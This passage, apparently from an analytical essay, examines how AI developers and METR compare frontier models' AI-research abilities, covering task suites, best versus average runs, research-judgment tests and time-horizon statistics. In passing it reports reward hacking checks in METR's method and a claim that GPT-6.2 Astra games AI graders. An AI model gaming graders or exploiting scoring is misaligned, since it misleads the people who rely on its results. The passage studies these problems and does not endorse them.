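Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on the kernels, forecasting and compiler tasks. On kernels it dropped below the 8-hour mark, which Opus 4.5 had passed. But it doubled Opus 4.5's speedup on the training task and did slightly better on the quadruped task and the second internal suite.

Setbacks like these are fairly common. The two cards cover four pairs of earlier and later models in the same tier: Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Opus 4.7 and 5, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The later model did worse in five of the 21 comparisons on individual tasks. Only Opus 4.7 did better than its predecessor on every task compared.

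Results look more consistent across tasks when the models are from clearly different tiers. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 on all five tasks that both models were tested on, even though Opus 4.7 came out nine days later. Small scoring errors are unlikely to change which model comes out ahead when one wins every task, but if two models split the tasks evenly, the comparison depends much more on which tasks the developer chose.

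### Best run or average run

Anthropic reports the best run for the kernel and quadruped tasks but the average for the training task. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model always produces a 300-fold speedup, while another produces a 450-fold speedup on one attempt in five and a 100-fold speedup on the rest. Over five typical attempts, the second model has the better best run, but its average is only 170-fold, compared with 300-fold for the first.

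The best run is the right measure for ruling out a capability, because a model whose best attempt falls short probably cannot do the task. It also suits kernel work, where an engineer can time every attempt and keep the fastest. An average is more relevant when it takes a lot of work to tell a good result from a bad one, as in much of research.

Best scores also rise with the number of attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54. A developer that gave its new model more attempts than the old one would tend to find an improvement even if the two were identical. Anthropic's tables don't give the number of attempts, so readers can't check for this.

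*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for seven models from seven developers. It uses 36 tasks: 15 in system optimization, 10 puzzles and challenges, 7 in model development and 4 in CUDA, which is used to program Nvidia's chips. Each task starts with a program that works but is deliberately poor. The model has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it, and an automatic checker then scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model attempted every task three times, and the 756 runs cost about $100,000 in model use.

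These were the four strongest models:

| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.681 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.076 below Opus 4.7 on average, but only 0.018 below on best runs. A reader could reasonably call the two models comparable based on best runs, but probably not based on averages. The order of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 also reversed between the two measures. Across all seven models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.237 for averages and 0.122 for best runs, so the models differed more in how reliably they found good solutions than in whether they could find them.

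GPT-5.5 was much cheaper than Opus 4.7, at $16.50 a run against $89.90 (both without discounts for repeated input). Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost a little over half as much as one run of Opus 4.7, and the best of the three scored higher than Opus 4.7's average. But running GPT-5.5 several times only helps if the user can identify the best run without spending much more.

CUDA was an exception. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.403 for averages and 0.414 for best runs, so the weakest models did not catch up even with three attempts. Opus 4.7 had the highest average and GPT-5.5 had the highest best-run score, but four tasks are too few to say much about either. The gaps were smallest on the puzzles, where GLM-5.2 narrowly had the highest average.

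### Similar scores, different weaknesses

Li and colleagues also looked at how the models reached their scores. They measured three things, using the checker's results during each run:

- Solution framing is how quickly the model finds an approach that leads to a good score.
- Execution is how reliably its changes run and give correct results.
- Feedback control is how well it keeps its gains and recovers from changes that make things worse.

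GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar average scores and the same score for solution framing (0.555). But GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889), and Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more changes that failed, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to lose progress. These weaknesses lowered their scores by about the same amount on these 36 tasks, but a different mix of tasks could easily favor one of them. In model development, for instance, the models rarely wrote code that failed but often lost their gains, while on CUDA tasks they often wrote code that failed but rarely lost their gains.

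The ranking also changed when the researchers gave the models experience from other tasks. The average score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose by 0.093, while that of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 0.017. A company whose models keep notes from one project to the next may therefore see different gaps between models from those in a test where every run starts fresh.

High scores in this study mostly reflect good engineering. The researchers used AI judges to look for new methods in each model's best solution to each task, and the judges found them in only 3 of the 252 solutions. The rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques.

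For the main comparison, the researchers ran every model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which might have favored Opus 4.7. When they ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in their own developers' tools, those models became more consistent, but the ranking did not change. The study ended two weeks before the release of Opus 5 and did not include any Mythos model, so it cannot show how those two compare. It is useful here mainly because it shows how much a judgment of "comparable" can depend on whether a developer reports best runs or averages.

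### How the suite saturated

By April 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting most tasks whose scores run from 0 to 1, because those tasks no longer distinguished between recent models. It kept reporting the compiler task, which no model has saturated, and tasks whose scores have no upper limit.

The kernel results show how a scale with an upper limit can hide large differences. Suppose Anthropic had reported the share of running time each model removed instead of the speedup. Opus 4.6, the weakest model in the table on this task, would score 99.47%, Mythos 5 would score 99.77%, and Opus 5 would score 99.78%. All six models would fall within about a third of a percentage point, and a reader would probably conclude that nothing had changed since Opus 4.5. But Opus 5's kernel takes 58% less time to run than Opus 4.6's, which matters to a company that runs a kernel constantly and pays for the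 running time.

A score without an upper limit can still level off. For example, the number of calculations a chip can do per second limits how fast a kernel can get. Anthropic counted Opus 5's quadruped score as a record, but it was only 1.4% above Mythos Preview's April score. The hard training task addresses this better than an open-ended scale alone, because it gives the models a harder starting point.

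Anthropic had already stopped relying on the suite to rule out capabilities by the time of Mythos Preview. It stated in that model's card that the model exceeded the top human marks on all tasks, but the card's table shows that it fell short on the compiler task.

Opus 5's forecasting result suggests that the original reasoning was also too strong. Opus 5 missed the 40-hour mark, which by that reasoning is evidence that it lacks an ability it needs to speed up research. But Opus 4.7, a weaker model by almost every other measure, reached the mark. A capable model can miss a mark because it chose a poor method or was unlucky, so one failure rules out less than the name "rule-out evaluation" implies. Failing most of the suite would be stronger evidence that a model lacks such an ability.

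In place of the suite, Anthropic now relies mostly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who draws on conversations with staff and observations of their work. The company admits that it is hard to show others the basis for this judgment, because models do so well on tasks that are clearly defined enough to become formal tests. The features that make a research task easy to score automatically also make it easy for a model to check its own work, so such tests will tend to overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

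### OpenAI's replacement tests

OpenAI ran into similar problems and replaced its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that one old test was close to saturation, and that another contained problems no model could solve under the test conditions. The new suite has five parts:

- The research debugging test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model must find misaligned behavior or faulty training environments without being told what to look for.
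- KernelGen 1P asks the model to write and speed up kernels for OpenAI's own hardware.
- NanoGPT asks it to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours and one chip to improve an existing model's score on a benchmark, with 12 combinations of models and benchmarks.
- MLE-Bench Revised contains 72 machine learning competition problems. The score is the model's rank among a set of strong reference solutions.

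The debugging test is probably the closest to real research because it uses problems that delayed researchers. It also has an obvious human comparison, whereas Anthropic's marks describe how long a person would need to reach a certain score.

But two of the new tests have upper limits that could hide future progress. The NanoGPT score is the share of training time removed:

score = (*baseline time* − *model's time*) / *baseline time*

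The best human solution scores 72.38% and is about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A solution twice as fast as that would score about 86%, and doubling the speed again would add only another 7 points. PostTrainBench Lite gives full marks for matching a reference version of the same model that was already trained to follow instructions, and nothing extra for beating it.

### How OpenAI compares its generations

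OpenAI describes most changes between its models in words. According to OpenAI, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra, were "meaningfully" better than GPT-5.5 at debugging and "substantially" better on NanoGPT. They also did better on PostTrainBench Lite but often relied on the same few strategies. At higher effort settings, OpenAI's models sometimes focused so narrowly on the test that their results got worse.

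OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one exact score for Astra, which OpenAI released in September as a tier above Sol. Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 32 out of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 91% if Astra attempted each bug once.

The smaller GPT-6 models did not show the same improvement. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored slightly lower on debugging than the GPT-5.6 models with the same names, and GPT-6 Sol also scored lower on kernels. The debugging drops may well be noise, since one bug is worth 2.4 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that the newer models do less work on each problem. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum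 (30.3% against 22.1%) by using many more. If the same is true of research tasks, GPT-6 Sol could score higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at a fixed number of tokens and still have a lower maximum score.

OpenAI has also cited similarity to an earlier model as a reason to skip these tests altogether. In August it released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says the company ran no AI self-improvement tests because Sol had similar capabilities to the July version on "several intelligence evaluations" and OpenAI considered it below High, the lower of the two risk levels in its safety framework. The risk was probably small because OpenAI was updating a model it had tested only a month earlier. But general intelligence tests are an indirect check for changes in research ability, and the debugging test alone would have provided better evidence.

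By November, OpenAI had placed its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its High category for AI self-improvement risk, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra below High only 11 weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section for the evaluations it uses to assess High capability in this area, so OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, still gives such tests a formal role in its decision.

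## Open-ended research and research judgment

A computer can time a kernel in seconds, so a model optimizing one in Anthropic's scored tasks can try an idea, see whether it helped, and try another. Feedback in much of AI research is slower and more expensive. If an experiment takes a week on hundreds of chips, someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing.

When models can test many ideas, their results can hide a difference in judgment. Suppose 5% of one model's ideas work and 10% of another's do, and one good idea is enough to do well. If each model can test 100 ideas overnight, both will almost certainly find one that works (99.4% of the time for the weaker model). If each can test only three, the weaker model succeeds 14% of the time and the stronger one 27%. Two models could therefore tie on every task in the previous section, even if one would succeed about twice as often on work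 that allows only a few experiments.

Training may widen such differences. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, explains that reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) has driven gains in coding and math because computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

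When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, the model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview on hard software tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. But on a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

### METR's three tasks

METR tested Mythos 5.1 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on Sunlight, which ends in a research report. A third task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of previously rated arguments. METR used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and LMCA again for Opus 5.5.

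The speedrun has a natural score, which is training time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, entrants in the public competition have cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 documented steps. LMCA scores are only as good as the ratings behind them, and research reports have no natural unit of quality.

In July, METR (2026) also estimated that when people work on the speedrun, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in labor. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 69 improvements and cost a little over $170,000. METR proposes using figures like these to find a model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the model. Researchers could then compare two models in dollars even after both had passed every human mark, which would solve one of the problems with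 Anthropic's suite. But the method requires a task with a score, so it would not work for Sunlight.

### Mythos 5.1

METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models, and supplemented these with its own tests. A source that it could not disclose made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

METR found that Mythos 5.1 generally outperformed public models on the three tasks, according to the findings Anthropic reproduced in the model's system card. It was "markedly better" than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Budget NanoGPT, but still below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA, which demanded the most judgment. An Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

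METR considered the speedrun score consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities that matter for AI research. But it suspected that these abilities alone were not enough to automate the field or speed it up drastically, because feedback is often sparser and more expensive in real research than in tests. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks, though the model would probably still speed researchers up noticeably.

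Anthropic called the same model's AI research abilities "comparable" to those of Mythos 5. That is hard to reconcile with METR's speedrun result if "comparable" means similar on every kind of task, but it could be a fair description of overall research ability. Anthropic had not run its own automated research suite on Mythos 5.1, so METR's test provided evidence that would normally have come from that suite. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized the models' training for tasks like the speedrun, in which case the result would be weaker evidence about research ability in general.

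METR's summary reports only that Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5) and Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5.1, so it doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with Mythos 5. A related experiment, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, found a difference between them. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times on a version of the speedrun about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Lower scores are better. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was at 3,010 and Opus 5 at 3,045. Their best results were 2,726 and 2,920, a gap more than five times as large.

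Fable 5's best result comes from a run listed at 8.7 days, and Opus 5's from one listed at 2.9 days, so Opus 5 might have closed some of the gap with more time. Still, the near tie after one day did not predict the gap between their best results, even on a task with a clear score.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing the model. Neither question is about whether Opus 5.5 is level with Mythos 5.1. METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

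Anthropic nevertheless wrote that external testing had produced findings "consistent with" its determination that Opus 5.5 was "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 but far from substituting for its researchers. Such consistency is weak support for the comparison with Mythos 5.1, because a model could be somewhat worse than Mythos 5.1, or much better, and still be far from replacing Anthropic's researchers.

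METR made a more direct comparison when it saw a "substantial step" from Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 on verifiable tasks. It based this primarily on Mythos 5.2's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one task and on the developer's own account. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research as a whole, but thought it unlikely.

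METR wrote these observations before finishing its 11-week investigation of Anthropic, and it refers readers to that investigation for a broader picture. The investigation gave METR more access, but METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

Mythos 5.2 is easier to compare with an earlier model on open-ended work in biology. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams of people used the model for 16 hours on a research problem. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos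 5.2, like earlier models, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel a small variation on existing work was.

By that measure, the work saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, but a familiar weakness remained. Anthropic had reported similar problems in the two previous models. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered genuinely novel, and it tended to extend a user's framing instead of challenging it. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found in Mythos 5.1. Judging whether an idea is new and worth pursuing is much the same problem in biology as in AI research.

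### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's update of November 20 added more tasks of this kind and extended its measure of how long a task models can finish. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but they remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

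In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. The test is demanding because the judges design evaluations for a living and know which ideas their colleagues have already tried. It also resembles the work that Anthropic's threshold concerns, since a company that wanted AI to run its research would need the AI to decide what to measure.

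However, a score of zero, like a perfect score, is not much help in comparing generations. If an old model and a new one both produce only useless designs, they get the same score, even if the new model's designs are far closer to being useful. One finer measure would be to have researchers pick the better of two designs, one from each model, without knowing which model made which.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. The comparison may slightly favor humans. Argument quality has no answer key, so the standard has to come from people's ratings, and human raters may share tastes with the people who set it. That could explain a small gap, but it would matter little if the gap were large.

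Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding will require much more work.

### Choosing between research proposals

A more direct test of research judgment would give models pairs of research proposals and check how often each model picks the one experts labeled as better. But comparing two generations this way would take a lot of pairs. Suppose that on a test of 100 pairs, guessing would match the experts 50% of the time, the best model matches them 60% of the time, and other people in the field match them 75% of the time.

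With 100 pairs, these percentages are quite imprecise. The standard error of a 60% score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Looked at from the other direction, a model that guessed every time would get between 40 and 60 pairs right in about 96% of tests. The best model's score is at the very top of that range.

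The best model's score is also the highest of several, which makes it less impressive. If ten models guessed independently, the highest score would average about 58%. The gap between the best model and humans is more reliable. If the human figure came from a similar number of judgments, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 13 points.

Suppose a newer model does better on scored tasks but gets 50% or a little less on the same test. This result has at least three possible explanations.

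With 100 pairs, a drop from 60% to 50% could easily be due to chance. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size would require around 385 pairs. Because all the models judge the same pairs, a paired test like the one OpenAI used for its safety prompts could require fewer, but probably still more than 100. Running each model many times would not fix the problem either, since that reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the variation due to which pairs happen to be in the test.

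Chance could also explain a score somewhat below 50%. A score is significantly worse than guessing, by the usual 5% standard, only if the model gets 39 or fewer pairs right. Testing several models makes it more likely that at least one will score that low by chance.

Experts disagree about which research is promising, so some labels would probably be wrong. If 25% were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would agree with only 75% of them, and a model that agreed with 60% would be picking the better proposal about 70% of the time. Random labeling errors therefore make models look closer to chance, and more alike, than they are.

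Random mistakes cannot push a model's expected score below 50%, so a model with a lower expected score must disagree with the experts systematically. Perhaps it prefers ambitious proposals and the experts prefer feasible ones. That would be a weakness in the model if the experts are right, and a flaw in the labels if researchers would have learned more from the ambitious proposals. A second panel of experts could help distinguish these cases. If the second panel agreed with the original labels and the newer model still did badly on the pairs that both panels found easy, flawed labels would be an unlikely explanation.

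The newer model may really be worse at this kind of judgment. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If training rewards a model for impressing graders, the proposals it favors could plausibly move away from those the experts favor. But Mowshowitz was writing about the model's general behavior, and a model that misreads its instructions can still be a decent judge of research.

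Noise would be the best first guess in this example, because the original 60% was barely distinguishable from chance. Regression would become more plausible if the newer model also did worse on a second, larger set of pairs.

### Diagnosing real problems at Anthropic

Anthropic's internal test CoBench falls somewhere between a scored task and open-ended research. The model gets a problem that Anthropic's engineers solved, along with a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before they solved it. The model has to find the root cause, and another model grades its answer against the cause that the engineers identified.

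Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 on CoBench, and both scored higher than Mythos 5. In an earlier run with a different set of problems, Mythos 5 scored somewhat lower than Mythos Preview, the model it replaced. CoBench scores therefore don't follow the order of release or the order of the tiers.

Anthropic doubted that Opus 5 was better than Mythos 5.1 at such work, since its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful. One possible explanation it gave for Opus 5's higher score is that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations with the same token budget. Anthropic did not think this affected the score much in absolute terms, but the gap between the two models was also small. It was more confident that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its human researchers, because it expected any model that could replace them to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

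CoBench is probably more relevant to AI research than biology results are, and on it the cheaper of the two supposedly tied models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, does better. However, every problem in the test has a known answer, and in each case someone had already noticed that something was wrong. A model could therefore do well on it without being any good at deciding what to investigate.

### What one or two long runs can establish

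The most realistic tests are long projects, which are expensive to run and grade, so developers tend to report very few. In one such test, before Mythos Preview was released, an outside tester (METR, according to the web page *METR*) gave the model a machine learning problem whose solution was unpublished, so the model could not have memorized it. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview found.

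Finding twice as many insights may well reflect a large improvement, but chance could also produce that gap. If the two models were equally likely to find any given insight, and found six between them out of ten chances, one of them would lead by at least four to two more than half the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the insights as independent. In a real project, finding one insight may lead straight to the next, or a poor decision on the first day may rule out three of them, so the result is closer to one observation per model than to five.

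The tester also noted that Mythos Preview judged ideas poorly, did not test its hypotheses enough, and drew overconfident conclusions. These observations are arguably more informative than the count, because a long project contains hundreds of decisions to examine, and a mistake that recurs throughout is unlikely to be an accident.

Anthropic reported only three runs of the 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 succeeded in its one run, and an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed in both of its runs. If the two models were equally reliable and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. A model that finished 70% of such projects could still fail twice in a row, and would do so 9% of the time. Mythos 5's single success would be unsurprising even if it finished only half of its projects.

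The way Opus 5 failed is better evidence than the count. It checked its own work endlessly on both attempts, which suggests a weakness that would probably show up again, although Anthropic might have fixed it before training ended.

If the difference is as large as it looks, a small number of runs could provide stronger evidence. For example, if Mythos 5 finished four out of four projects and Opus 5 finished none out of four, the difference would be statistically significant. At $10,000 a project, those eight runs would cost $80,000. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. If the true completion rates on such projects are 80% for Mythos 5 and 60% for Opus 5, Anthropic would need about 80 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, which would cost around $1.6 million.

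## Comparing models by the length of task they can finish

Running 80 long projects on each model is too expensive for a routine comparison, but a couple of hundred shorter tasks are affordable. METR uses shorter tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. One of its researchers explains what such a number means in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

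A model's time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, but people often mistake it for how long the model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in much less time.

### How METR calculates a horizon

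The calculation has four steps:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
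2. METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

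Let *t* be the human time for a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon, and *k* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

This means that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, so every doubling of the task's length divides the odds by the same amount. Suppose two invented models attempt the same number of tasks at each of six lengths, with these success rates:

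| Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |

Model A's odds are 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 1 to 4 on four-hour tasks. Doubling the task length twice divides the odds by 16, so each doubling divides them by 4, and *k* is 2. Model B's odds halve with each doubling, so its *k* is 1. Both curves cross 50% at two hours. Real results are scattered around the curve, and METR uses software to find the *h* and *k* that fit them best.

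### Equal at 50%, unequal at 80%

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which it reads off the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). That is one hour for Model A and 30 minutes for Model B. The two models have the same 50% horizon, but Model A is the better choice when a failure would do serious harm. Model B is more likely to finish tasks longer than their shared 50% horizon.

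The 50% and 80% horizons also ranked models differently in the summer of 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results when GPT-5 came out. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the lead with 20 minutes. According to a comment in the discussion of *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs*, Grok 4 had odd failures on tasks that take people two seconds and two minutes. A few failures like that make the fitted curve less steep, which shortens the 80% horizon.

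The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on long tasks. If Model A's success rate on eight-hour tasks rose from 6% to 30% and nothing else changed, refitting the curve would raise its 50% horizon from 2 hours to about 2 hours 29 minutes but lower its 80% horizon from 60 minutes to 56. METR called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

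A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always solves with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two models with the same horizon could therefore solve largely different tasks.

For the same reason, repeating a task gives less information than adding a new one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a model's runs on a given task all had the same result 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, METR's curves would predict about 60%.

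### The first two task suites

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of new, shorter software tasks. The best public model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, and METR estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The suite had few tasks of the lengths at which the newest models were starting to fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where most of the progress of 2025 occurred, according to the Opus 4.5 discussion.

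METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the others. The table gives some of the old and new horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
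| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The additional long tasks in version 1.1 helped most with Opus 4.5, reducing the top of its interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The same models also compared differently on the new suite. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Compared with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, its horizon went from about 54 times as long to about 91 times. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so METR's doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Comparing one model's horizon from an old suite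 with another's from a new one is therefore risky, especially when claiming that the models are about equal.

### When a model outruns the tasks

Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to nearly 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

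The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

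METR calculates its intervals by drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. If a sample leaves out most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve declines very slowly and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. There are many more short tasks, so the lower end is less sensitive to which ones the sample includes. This is why the interval extends 5.5-fold above the estimate but only 2.3-fold below it.

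With so few failures, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when there is little data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The fix therefore narrowed the measured gap between generations.

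In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million. This expense helps explain why so many of the human times for long tasks are estimated rather than measured.

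### The November 2026 tasks

Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added tasks that METR estimates take people far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 working hours, or more than three eight-hour days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

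The doubling time makes it possible to convert a ratio between two horizons into a lead in time:

lead in months = 3.6 × log₂(*longer horizon* / *shorter horizon*)

A model with twice the horizon of another is 3.6 months ahead by this measure, and one with 1.5 times the horizon is about two months ahead.

Anthropic's releases of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were 45 days apart. By the same conversion, the longest horizon grows by about a third in that time at this pace. Even with the larger suite of January 2026, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to more than twice it. With intervals that wide, two separately reported horizons could not show whether Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5 or a third ahead of it.

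### What "ten times the horizon" means

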